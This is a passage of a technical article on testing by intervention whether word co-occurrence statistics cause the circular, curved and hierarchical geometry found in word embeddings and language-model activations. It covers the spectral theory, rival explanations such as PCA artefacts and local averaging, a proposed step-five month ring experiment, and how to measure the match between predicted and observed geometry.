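# Testing by intervention whether training-data statistics cause spectral geometry in neural representations

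## What the spectral account claims

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It represents each word or concept as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network either stores this vector among its weights (an embedding) or computes it while processing text (an activation vector). Nobody sets these numbers by hand, yet the vectors for related concepts often form very regular arrangements. The vectors for the twelve months lie close to a circle, in calendar order. Those for historical years lie along a curve, and a linear formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from its vector.

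The spectral account is one explanation of these arrangements. It starts from a table of which words occur near which others in the training text. Linear algebra can split this table into patterns ranked by strength. According to the spectral account, learning from the text makes the representations follow the strongest patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version, with proofs for simple word-embedding models and comparisons with a two-billion-parameter language model. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the statistics in the table produced the geometry in the network, since a resemblance between the two is not yet evidence of this.

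Representation geometry is the arrangement of a set of vectors relative to one another, described by their distances or, equivalently, their inner products. Rotating the whole set changes the coordinates but not the distances, so individual coordinates mean little. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to choose axes. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the set varies most, then finds the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Vectors for the twelve months vary along at most eleven independent directions, however many coordinates each vector has. If two of those directions account for most of the variation, a two-dimensional plot shows most of the geometry.

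### Counting which words occur together

Karkada and colleagues took English Wikipedia and kept its 25,000 commonest words, which left 2.72 billion words of running text. Whenever two words stood within 16 places of each other they counted the pair, with more weight for closer pairs. Let P(i, j) be the share of all such pairs that consists of words i and j, and P(i) the share of word i on its own. If writers drew words at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The co-occurrence matrix M* records the departure from that baseline:

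M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts scores 0, and a pair that occurs twice as often scores 2/3. A pair that never occurs scores −2, and no pair can exceed +2. The values stay close to those of an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)). For the pair at twice the chance rate, PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67. The two measures diverge for pairs that are rare relative to chance, and PMI is minus infinity for a pair that never occurs.

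M* has one row and one column per word, so one can read it as a data graph, with words as nodes and the entries as link weights. The matrix can also act on a pattern, which assigns one number to each word. It replaces the number at word i with a weighted sum of the numbers at all the words, using row i as the weights. This changes the shape of most patterns, but a few are only multiplied by a constant. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the constant is its eigenvalue.

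Because M* is symmetric, its eigenvectors are orthogonal and the whole table is the sum of their contributions. Each eigenvector contributes to the entry for words i and j its eigenvalue times its value at i times its value at j. For example, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue that is positive on winter words and negative on summer words raises the entries for pairs from the same season and lowers those for mixed pairs. A mode is an eigenvector viewed as a pattern of values over the words, and the leading modes of M* are those with the largest eigenvalues.

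### Why word embeddings follow the leading modes

The word-embedding model word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word a vector of d numbers. Training raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur together in the text and lowers it when a random draw pairs them. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives the solution that a close approximation of this training reaches.

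Write u for the inner product of the vectors of words i and j. The word2vec loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a sum of logarithmic terms in u. The 2025 paper replaces them by their Taylor approximation around u = 0, up to the term in u². It also weights the word pairs so that very frequent ones do not swamp the sum, much as word2vec itself skips many occurrences of words like "the". What remains for each pair, up to a constant factor, is

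¼u² − ½M*(i, j)u = ¼[u − M*(i, j)]² − ¼M*(i, j)²

The last term does not depend on the vectors, so all training can do is shrink the squared gap between the inner product and the entry of M*.

Now stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W. The inner products form the table WWᵀ, and the training problem is to bring WWᵀ as close to M* as possible. Since W has only d columns, WWᵀ has room for at most d modes. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result on approximating matrices, settles which: provided the d largest eigenvalues of M* are not negative, the best choice keeps those d modes and drops the rest. Call the m-th of them φₘ and its eigenvalue λₘ. It has to contribute λₘφₘ(i)φₘ(j) to the inner product of words i and j, and it does so if word i has the coordinate

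φₘ(i) × √|λₘ|

because the two square roots multiply to λₘ. The embedding is the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, up to a rotation of the whole set. Modes with large eigenvalues stretch the cloud of words furthest, which is why PCA finds them first.

The absolute value matters for negative eigenvalues. A matrix times its own transpose has no negative eigenvalues, so a model with a single table W learns only positive modes. Ordinary word2vec trains a second table, W′, for words as context. W′ can carry the minus sign, and a negative mode enters W scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. The derivation for two tables requires a special initialization in which W′ starts as a rotated copy of W.

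The two approximations reduce word2vec's accuracy only slightly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and 2 billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec correctly completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies (such as "man is to woman as king is to queen"). The approximated model that Karkada and colleagues trained completed 65.1%, and factorising M* directly, without training, gave 66.3%. Factorising PMI directly gave only 8.4%, because the fit mostly reflects word pairs that hardly ever occur. The principal components of word2vec and the approximated model also matched closely. These results are good evidence that M* is the right table for word2vec. The 2025 experiments did not test GloVe, the other well-known embedding model of that generation.

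### A ring of twelve months

The modes of a table over 25,000 words come out of a computer. Those of a small graph one can work out by hand, and for this the usual tool is the graph Laplacian. The adjacency matrix A of a graph lists the weights of its edges. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights at that node, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

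L = D − A

If each node i has a value f(i), then fᵀLf equals the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times [f(i) − f(j)]². *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) uses this quantity to measure smoothness. It is small when strongly connected nodes have similar values. For an eigenvector of length one, it equals the eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues vary slowly along the edges. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method of Belkin and Niyogi that *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) describes, uses these eigenvectors as coordinates for drawing a graph. If the spectral account is right, neural networks produce much the same drawing without being programmed to do so.

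Put the months on a ring, from n = 0 for January to n = 11 for December, with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours, December and January included. Every degree is 2. The Laplacian therefore replaces the value at a month by twice that value minus the values at the months before and after. Try a wave with k cycles per year, f(n) = cos(2πkn/12). By the addition formula for cosines,

2f(n) − f(n − 1) − f(n + 1) = [2 − 2cos(2πk/12)] f(n)

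The wave comes back as itself, multiplied by the bracket, and the same holds for the sine. That gives all twelve modes:

| Cycles per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Number of modes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | the same value for every month |
| 1 | 0.268 | 2 | one wave around the year |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | two waves |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | three waves |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | four waves |
| 5 | 3.732 | 2 | five waves |
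| 6 | 4 | 1 | alternating plus and minus |

The two modes with eigenvalue 0.268 place the months on a circle. With the cosine as the horizontal coordinate and the sine as the vertical one, January sits at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months spaced between them at 30-degree steps. Because the two modes share an eigenvalue, any rotation of the pair gives an equally valid pair of eigenvectors. The calculation therefore determines the plane and the order of the months around the circle, but not January's position on it.

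The modes of interest have the smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian L but the largest eigenvalues of A or M*. On the ring, L is twice the identity matrix minus A, so L and A have the same eigenvectors in opposite order. On a graph whose nodes have unequal degrees, the eigenvectors of L and A can differ. M* also has negative entries, which an ordinary Laplacian does not allow for. Anyone making a prediction from "the data graph" therefore has to specify which matrix they are using.

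### From distance to waves

In real text, April co-occurs with October as well as with May, so a ring with edges only between neighbours is too crude. Karkada and colleagues instead assume translation symmetry, meaning that P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) times a function of only the distance between i and j. January and March then occur together as often, relative to chance, as June and August. The months in Wikipedia text nearly satisfy this assumption. M* falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. The main deviation is in a month's co-occurrence with itself, which shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount and so does not change their order.

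Under this symmetry, each row of the month table is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and the calculation for the ring carries over almost unchanged. The months a places ahead of and behind a given month have the same weight C(a), and a wave's values at those two months add up to 2cos(2πka/12) times its value at the given month. Each pair therefore gives the same wave multiplied by a number, and so does the sum over all pairs. This makes the waves eigenvectors for any function C, which sets only the eigenvalues. This is the core of the 2026 paper's theorem that, for evenly spaced concepts on a closed loop or on a grid that wraps around in several dimensions, the principal components of the embeddings are Fourier modes, that is, sine and cosine waves.

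An exponential fall-off also orders the modes, giving slower waves larger eigenvalues. The once-a-year pair then dominates, so a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle. A third axis adds a twice-a-year wave, which bends the circle into a saddle. Historical years do not wrap around, so the paper derives waves with non-integer frequencies for them, and these trace an open curve. The 48 contiguous US states do not fit an even grid, so the paper computes their modes numerically and finds patterns that vary slowly across the map. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to taxonomies, where distance is the number of steps along a tree and the average entry of M* again decays with distance.

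The theorem needs two further assumptions, and neither holds in practice. One is that the embedding dimension is at least the rank of M*, which is the number of its modes with a non-zero eigenvalue. If so, and if M* has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products of the month vectors reproduce the month entries of M* exactly, regardless of the other words. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so they keep only the leading modes of the whole table, and the other words also affect how the months are represented.

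A LessWrong post, *semantic phonons lattice vibrations in ai internals*, reports a failure in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 400,000 words, where the months formed a loose arc and their order was largely lost. The post attributes this to the low dimension. That may be part of the reason, but Karkada and colleagues got a well-ordered circle from 1,000 dimensions and 25,000 words, which is also far short of a full table. They left "May" out of the PCA for word embeddings because it is also a verb. The choice of embedding model could matter as much as the dimension.

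The other assumption is that M* is positive semi-definite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. An appendix to the 2026 paper therefore replaces M* with its matrix absolute value, which has the same modes but makes every eigenvalue positive, and proves the theorem again assuming that this table is also translation-symmetric. The theorem still predicts waves, but the predicted sizes are less accurate because the authors fit their curves to M* itself, which is easier to measure. They acknowledge that they typically miss the absolute scale of the modes but get the relative sizes and the frequencies right.

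### Proof for word embeddings, observation in Gemma 2 2B

For word embeddings, each step from the text to the circle is mathematical, given the approximations. Karkada and colleagues made the word embeddings in the 2026 plots by diagonalising M* directly and applying the square-root formula, not by running word2vec. The match between theory and embeddings in these plots therefore tests whether Wikipedia has the assumed symmetry, but not whether a learning network ends up with the modes of M*, because the method builds those modes in. The evidence that a network does so comes from the 2025 comparison with word2vec.

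There is no such proof for language models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month in turn. They recorded the activation vector at the last token (a unit of text) in each of the model's 26 layers and applied PCA. The months form a circle much like the predicted one, years form an open curve, and the states form patterns that vary slowly across the map. The prediction for the states uses map distances between them instead of word counts, along with two parameters that the researchers chose by eye. They report that this choice makes little difference to the patterns. The predictions for months and years came from Wikipedia counts, not from Gemma's own training text, so their agreement with the results does not come from fitting a curve to Gemma.

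The agreement is also incomplete, and word counts don't obviously explain the exceptions. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit, and its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than their distance in time would suggest. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and was left out of the analysis. "May" on its own lies off the circle and moves towards it once the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

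Karkada and colleagues suggest that a theory of word2vec could carry over to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They point to earlier findings that transformers learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, so later learning could build on pairwise statistics. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes closer to the real case by analysing an idealised next-token predictor, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training-data statistics. However, *Beyond Co-occurence* raises a problem specific to next-token prediction. A long context hardly ever recurs, so the training data pair it with a single next word, and different contexts share almost no continuations from which a model could learn that they are similar. Nobody has yet derived the month circle for a transformer that learns from ordinary text, and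 whether the spectral account holds there needs to be tested by experiment.

### Two causal claims

Discussions of this geometry often conflate two claims. The first is that statistics of the training data produce the geometry. The second is that the geometry produces behaviour, for example that a model uses the circle of months to answer "What month is five months after November?" IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, makes the second claim in a research summary that describes day and month circles as "the actual variables driving modular arithmetic computations".

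Word statistics could cause the geometry without the network using it, and the network could use the geometry without word statistics having caused it. For example, word statistics might produce a circle of months that has no effect on the rest of the network. Alternatively, the network might use the circle for calendar arithmetic, but the circle might have formed because that arithmetic helps predict text, and would have formed even with quite different co-occurrence counts. Proving that a model uses its month circle therefore gives no evidence about why the circle formed.

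A correlation shows that two things occur together in a system where nobody has intervened. The agreement between Wikipedia's month table and Gemma's month vectors is a correlation, and a common cause could explain it. The calendar affects the counts of month pairs, but it also affects dates, lists, school terms and mentions of snow, and a network could learn the order of the months from any of these. Linear decoding is similarly limited as evidence about behaviour. If a researcher fits a formula that predicts the year from a vector, a successful fit shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

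In an intervention, an experimenter changes one part of a system and leaves the rest of the process as it was, to see whether something else changes in response. To test the claim about data, the experimenter changes the training text or its statistics, trains the network on the altered version, and measures the resulting geometry. A prompt can also supply new statistics without retraining. To test the claim about behaviour, the experimenter leaves the trained weights alone, removes or replaces the component of the activation vectors along the predicted directions, and measures the model's answers.

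Even in a clean intervention on the data, the experimenter has to choose carefully which statistic to change. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M* to zero and still recovered a circle of months in the right order, so the circle cannot come only from the counts among the twelve months.

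## Stating a prediction that rival explanations do not share

Before changing any data, an experimenter has to decide which geometry would support the spectral account and which would count against it. A circle of months in calendar order is a poor test, because many processes produce one, including some that involve neither language nor learning.

### Why PCA finds waves almost everywhere

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that the principal components of a long random walk, in which a point takes each step in a new random direction, are cosine waves when the space has very many dimensions. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). This component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Plotted against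 each other, these two trace a parabola, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

The waves appear because points close together on the path share most of their steps. Similarity therefore falls with separation in time, much as M* falls with the interval between two months. If the walk must end where it began, the similarity matrix becomes circulant and the first two components are a sine and a cosine, so the walk plots as a circle even though its steps are random.

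Geneticists have faced the same problem. From 1978, Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) simulated a 31-by-31 grid of populations that exchanged migrants at the same constant rate everywhere, and sampled 225 of them. The first component was a gradient across the grid, and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound. Across ten runs with independent histories, even the directions of the two gradients roughly agreed in about 10 of the 45 possible pairs, so two maps can match in detail without a shared history.

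In neuroscience, too, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that smooth signals, or copies of one brief signal shifted in time, produce oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted copies. If neuron i responds to a signal z(t) with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its response is roughly aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t). One bell-shaped signal thus produces a second component shaped like its slope, which rises and then falls below zero. Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), points out that very different datasets can share similar components, which makes it hard to infer from the components where the data came from.

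The month circle reflects a real pattern, since January's vector is closer to February's than to July's. But PCA produces a circle from almost any decline in similarity with calendar distance, so the circle is evidence of that decline but very weak evidence about its cause.

### Six rival explanations

The similarity between the vectors of neighbouring months has at least six possible explanations besides the spectral account. For each one, a change to the experiment would make its prediction differ from the spectral account's.

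| Explanation | How it could arrange the words | Change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | Words of similar frequency get similar vectors | Make all words equally frequent |
| Latent variable | The season shifts the counts of many words at once, and the month vectors follow the season | Generate the training sequences from the graph alone |
| Prior semantics | The model learned the calendar in earlier training | Use a graph that contradicts the calendar |
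| Tokenisation | Words that split into tokens in similar ways get similar vectors | Use one-token words and reassign them to nodes between runs |
| Task demands | The arrangement helps with the task, whatever the counts | Choose a graph whose predicted arrangement serves the task no better than the rival arrangement |
| Local averaging | Network layers blend the vectors of neighbouring tokens | Feed the same sequences to an untrained network |

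The prediction already excludes word frequency, because M* depends only on the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)). A word that becomes twice as common without changing its associations keeps the same entries in M*. A network can still represent frequency for other reasons, and frequency may then take up one of the leading components.

The latent variable differs from the other rival explanations because it can act through the word counts. Karkada and colleagues themselves use one to explain why the month circle remains when they remove the month–month counts. This explanation competes with the narrow claim that the counts among the twelve months produce the circle, but it is compatible with the broader claim that the whole table of counts does.

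Local averaging can produce nearly circular geometry from random vectors without changing any parameters. For example, each node on a twelve-node ring starts with a random vector, and each round replaces every vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This multiplies a wave that goes q times around the ring by ½ + ½cos(2πq/12). The factor is 0.933 for the slowest waves (q = 1) and 0.75 for the next (q = 2). After ten rounds, the slowest pair holds about 99% of the remaining variance around the mean, and the vectors lie almost on a circle. A network layer that blends each token's vector with the preceding one does something similar when the text is a walk around a ring.

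### A ring that links months five apart

An experimenter can make the data graph differ from the calendar by linking each month to the months five places ahead and five places behind. January's neighbours are then June and August. Following the links visits all twelve months before returning to the start: January, June, November, April, September, February, July, December, May, October, March, August. The graph is still a ring of twelve months, like the calendar, but the months are in a different order.

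The calculation for the calendar ring needs only one change. A wave with k cycles per year now satisfies

2f(n) − f(n − 5) − f(n + 5) = [2 − 2cos(2π × 5k/12)] f(n)

so all the old waves are still eigenvectors. In the table below, the slowest modes are those with small Laplacian eigenvalues and the leading modes of M* are those with large ones. The M* columns assume an endless random walk on the step-five ring. One column counts only pairs of months one step apart in the walk, and the other counts pairs one or two steps apart with equal weight.

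| Cycles per year (k) | Laplacian, calendar ring | Laplacian, step-five ring | M*, one step | M*, one or two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 3.732 | −5.94 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | −3.43 | −2.40 |
| 5 | 3.732 | 0.268 | 5.94 | 10.60 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | −6.86 | 1.80 |

The waves with one and five cycles swap places between the two Laplacian columns, and the others do not move. The leading pair on the step-five ring has five cycles per year, which puts each month 150 degrees further round the circle than the month before. Joining the months in calendar order draws a twelve-pointed star, while joining the linked months draws the outline of the circle. An unlabelled PCA plot would show the same twelve evenly spaced points on a circle for both graphs.

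This makes the pair of graphs a good test of several rival explanations. A random walk visits every node of either ring equally often, so frequency favours neither arrangement. A model that falls back on calendar structure it learned earlier produces one cycle per year, not five. A task such as adding months to a date would not explain why the star appeared instead of the ordinary circle, because on both, adding a month is a rotation by a fixed angle and all twelve months have separate positions. (With two, three, four or six cycles per year, some months would coincide.)

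The step-five ring does not rule out local averaging, because blending the vectors of tokens that are adjacent in a step-five walk also produces the star. Ruling it out requires a test on the untrained network or an intervention on the layers that do the blending.

In the M* columns, the same graph can give a clear prediction or an unclear one, depending on how far apart two words can be and still count as a pair. Word2vec with two tables learns negative modes too, so only the size of each eigenvalue matters. If the experimenter counts only pairs one step apart, the waves with one and five cycles tie at 5.94 and the alternating pattern exceeds both, so the spectral account does not predict a clean star. This happens because every step on the ring leads from an odd-numbered month to an even-numbered one or back. Including pairs two steps apart breaks the tie. Linked months then score 1 in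 M*, as does each month with itself, months two links apart score 0.4, and all other pairs score −2. The five-cycle waves now lead with 10.60, against 0.20 for the one-cycle waves.

### When the choice of matrix matters

On any graph whose nodes all have the same degree, such as the ring, the Laplacian and the adjacency matrix A have the same eigenvectors, but in opposite order when ranked by eigenvalue. M* also has these eigenvectors if it counts only pairs one step apart, because it then has one value for linked pairs and another for all the rest. With wider windows, M* still shares the eigenvectors on a ring, where all three matrices are circulant, but it may not on less symmetric graphs with equal degrees.

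Every node in a ring or a wrap-around grid has the same degree, so the graph's adjacency matrix and Laplacian share the same eigenvectors. Finding those eigenvectors in a model's representations therefore can't show which matrix explains them. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which transformers trained on graphs reproduced the top eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. On a graph with equal degrees, that result would support an explanation based on the Laplacian equally well.

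The adjacency matrix A and the Laplacian make different predictions when nodes have unequal degrees. In a graph with a hub linked to four outer nodes that have no other links, the leading eigenvector of A is 2 at the hub and 1 at each outer node, with eigenvalue 2. Subtracting the mean leaves a contrast between the hub and the outer nodes in the proportion 4 to −1. The Laplacian has the same contrast as an eigenvector, but with its largest eigenvalue, 5. Its slowest non-constant modes, with eigenvalue 1, put the hub at zero and spread the outer nodes around it. The first component should therefore set the hub apart from the other nodes if the representations follow the adjacency matrix, whereas the hub should sit in the middle of them if the representations follow the Laplacian.

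For a random walk on any such graph, the share of visits to node i is its degree dᵢ divided by the sum S of all degrees. For pairs one step apart, the ratio that determines M* is therefore S × A(i, j)/(dᵢdⱼ). This ratio is smaller for a link between two hubs than for a link between two nodes with few neighbours, which gives a third ordering of the evidence.

But with irregular graphs, frequency is again a rival explanation, because a random walk visits the hub more often than the other nodes. In the five-node example, the hub makes up half of the sequence, and that alone might explain a first component that separates it from the rest. One remedy is to compare only nodes of equal degree. Another is to run two experiments, one with a step-five ring to control for frequency and the calendar, and one with an irregular graph to choose between the matrices.

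### Trees, chords and stars

A ring predicts pairs of waves. Other graphs predict patterns that a generic smooth process would be less likely to imitate, and a tree is the simplest. Put eight species at the tips of a balanced tree, with two kingdoms, two groups in each kingdom and two species in each group. Let the entry of the co-occurrence table be a for a species with itself, b for two species in one group, c for different groups in the same kingdom and d for different kingdoms, with a > b > c > d. The non-constant modes are then:

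- one contrast between the kingdoms, with eigenvalue a + b + 2c − 4d
- two contrasts between groups within a kingdom, with eigenvalue a + b − 2c
- four contrasts between species within a group, with eigenvalue a − b

The kingdom contrast exceeds the group contrasts by 4(c − d), and the group contrasts exceed the species contrasts by 2(b − c). Broad divisions therefore always come before fine ones. The modes come in sets of one, two and four, whereas an evenly spaced ring would give pairs.

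Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, prove the coarse-to-fine order for word2vec embeddings under mild conditions on how co-occurrence decays with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" relations. They find the order in word2vec across many samples of the WordNet tree, and also in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. They conclude that such geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. That is a fair reading, but WordNet also records what words mean, so a model that learned meanings by some route other than word counts could show the same order. An experimenter could separate these explanations by assigning words to the tree at random and training a model on text whose co-occurrences follow the new tree.

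Symmetry groups also give specific predictions. A symmetry group is a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo, such as the twelve shifts of the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the translation-symmetry theorem from shifts to groups in general. If a group's rearrangements leave M* unchanged, the group determines the possible modes, and only their order and size depend on the text.

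Storan and colleagues' main example is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves every note of a chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Together they form a group in which, unlike with calendar shifts, the order of operations can change the result. The prediction is that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same radius, in the same plane and interleaved. Storan and colleagues counted about 24,000 chord occurrences in 371 Bach chorales. A table symmetric under both transposition and inversion, which has 19 free numbers, accounted for 82.2% of the variation in the measured M*. A table symmetric under transposition alone, which has 26, accounted for 83.0%. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to the 82.2%.

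In the leading plane, chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart are neighbours, and chords one semitone apart are separated by 150 degrees. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, and it shows the star from the step-five ring in real data. A theory based only on pitch being cyclic would give no reason to expect this arrangement rather than a circle in semitone order. The predicted positions match those of the chord embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, as with the month plots of Karkada and colleagues, the embeddings come directly from M*, so the match tests only the symmetry of the data.

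ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, shows the same arrangement with a cosine of 0.91. Storan and colleagues derived the prediction here from the inner products of the network's own activations, used in place of M*, and they chose the layer in which the expected pattern was strong. The result therefore shows that the network's geometry has the symmetry, but not that chord counts in the training data predict the sizes and positions.

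They also reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found to lie on a sphere in several language models. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the modes should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. These come in sets of three, five, seven and so on, and a plain sphere uses only the first set. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, further sets followed in the predicted order, although the first component mostly reflected a contrast between stars and constellations, which shifted the harmonics to later components. Five of the seven models showed this order.

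Whether text statistics are responsible is much less clear. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with position in the sky (0.01). In four stargazing guides the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.45, but the researchers had chosen those four from 24 astronomy books because their correlations were significant. They suggest that the models were trained on far more text of this kind, which is plausible and could be tested by training models with and without it.

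### Measuring the match

When the prediction is a plane, such as the five-cycle plane on the step-five ring, principal angles compare it with the plane that the representations occupy. If the columns of a matrix U are the predicted modes and the columns of V are the observed component scores, with each set orthonormal, then the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. Rotating the modes within either subspace does not change the singular values, which is essential when two modes share an eigenvalue.

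The number of modes compared affects how well the test separates the rival predictions. With two modes, the predictions do not overlap, because the one-cycle and five-cycle planes are at right angles. With four modes, both predictions also include the two-cycle pair, so they share half their dimensions. For twelve months, the average squared cosine between a predicted subspace of r dimensions and a random one is r/11, so with all eleven modes the match is perfect whatever the data. If the cutoff keeps only one mode from a pair with equal eigenvalues, the prediction is arbitrary. Splitting a pair with nearly equal eigenvalues is almost as bad, since a little noise can mix its modes.

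Principal angles ignore how large each mode is. Correlating the entries of the observed and predicted Gram matrices, the tables of inner products between the centred vectors, takes size into account. Over the 66 pairs of different months, the correlation between an exact calendar circle and an exact five-cycle star is −0.22, so this measure also distinguishes the two. The largest modes dominate the correlation, which can hide a failed prediction in the smaller ones. Because the 66 entries come from only twelve vectors, they are not independent, and the usual significance formula for a correlation exaggerates the evidence. Shuffling the month labels and recomputing the correlation avoids this problem.

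Shuffling the labels is also necessary when the measure involves fitting. Storan and colleagues rotated each predicted plane for the months to fit the embeddings and reported an average cosine of 0.96. The same procedure gave 0.35 with shuffled labels, so the match should be judged against 0.35 rather than zero.

Dirichlet energy extends the Laplacian's measure of smoothness from single values to vectors. With xᵢ for the vector of node i and w(i, j) for the weight of an edge, it is the sum over all edges

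E = Σ w(i, j) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The energy E is at its minimum, zero, when all the vectors are identical and there is no geometry. Halving every vector also cuts E to a quarter without changing the arrangement. A fall in raw energy during training or over the course of a prompt may therefore mean only that the vectors are shrinking or converging. Dividing E by the total squared distance of the vectors from their mean removes this problem. On the calendar ring, the calendar circle has a normalized energy of 0.268, the five-cycle star has 3.73, and vectors in random positions average 2.18.

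Normalised energy still can't identify the shape. The sine and cosine of the leading pair have the same eigenvalue, so a circle, a flattened ellipse and a straight line through the centre all give 0.268. On the line, months on opposite sides of the circle can land on the same point. Low energy means that linked nodes are close together on average. The angles or the Gram matrix are also needed to check whether the representations fill the predicted plane.

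### What to fix before running the test

An experimenter could rescue a failed prediction by changing any of these choices, so they should be made before seeing any representations. For the step-five ring, the graph is the ring together with a list of random assignments of words to nodes, so that similarities in spelling or meaning don't match the predicted order every time. The operator is M*, with a window that includes pairs two steps apart. The number of modes is two, because the leading two modes share an eigenvalue and the next two are the same for both rings.

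Picking the best-matching layer after seeing the results also inflates the match. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be 74%. The true figure is lower because real layers resemble one another. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can name a layer in advance, choose it on separate data, or report the average over all layers. If the analysis searches for the best match, the null model has to include the same search. Storan and colleagues did this for the star data. They looked for the best three-dimensional subspace among the first four components, then repeated the search with shuffled objects. The cosine was 0.92 for the real labels and 0.12 after shuffling.

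A null model should keep everything about the data except the property under test. Shuffling the labels destroys all smoothness, so doing better than this null shows that the words have some order but not that the order comes from the chosen graph. A model trained on the calendar ring is a stricter comparison because its data have the same frequencies and eigenvalues, and only the names differ. Shuffling is most informative when a pattern remains afterward. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* reanalyzes neural recordings and reports that rotations in the PCA plots remained after the experimental conditions were randomly shuffled for each neuron. The rotations therefore did not depend on how different neurons responded together to a particular condition.

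The failure criterion must apply only to models that have learned the graph. A model that cannot name a valid next month has not learned it, so its geometry is not evidence for or against the spectral account. For the remaining models, one workable rule is to compare the shares of variance in the five-cycle and one-cycle planes, each of which would be about 18% for randomly placed vectors. The prediction fails unless the five-cycle share exceeds both the one-cycle share and the five-cycle share in models trained on the calendar ring.

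## Deleting the co-occurrences between target words

Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia table has 625 million entries, 144 of which record how often one month name occurs near another. They deleted those 144 entries, and the months still formed a circle. The deletion should have broken the circle if the months form it because April occurs near May more often than near October.

### The month edit

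They set P(i, j) to P(i)P(j) for every pair of months, which made all 144 month-month entries of M* zero, including each month's entry with itself. They then computed embeddings from the edited table with the square-root formula, keeping 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words. PCA on the month vectors, with May left out as before, again gave a circle in calendar order. The inner products of the month vectors were also close to the original month entries, so both the order and the approximate values could be recovered from the rest of the table.

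The paper's abstract gives the example of removing all sentences that contain two months, but this would push the entries towards −2 instead of zero. The difference matters little for the circle. If all the entries in the month block are equal, multiplying a wave by the block adds up the wave's values over the year, which sum to zero. Both edits therefore remove the calendar order from the block.

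The embedding does not reproduce the zeros exactly. In a model with one vector per word, January's entry with itself is the squared length of January's vector. If that entry were zero, the vector would be zero, and so would January's inner products with "snow" and every other word. January has 24,988 entries with words that are not months, and the best fit to the whole table gets most of those roughly right but misses the zeros. A model with separate word and context vectors can match the zeros, given enough dimensions, because each entry is then the inner product of a word vector and a context vector. Matching them still doesn't force the word vectors into any particular arrangement.

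### Ten seasonal words

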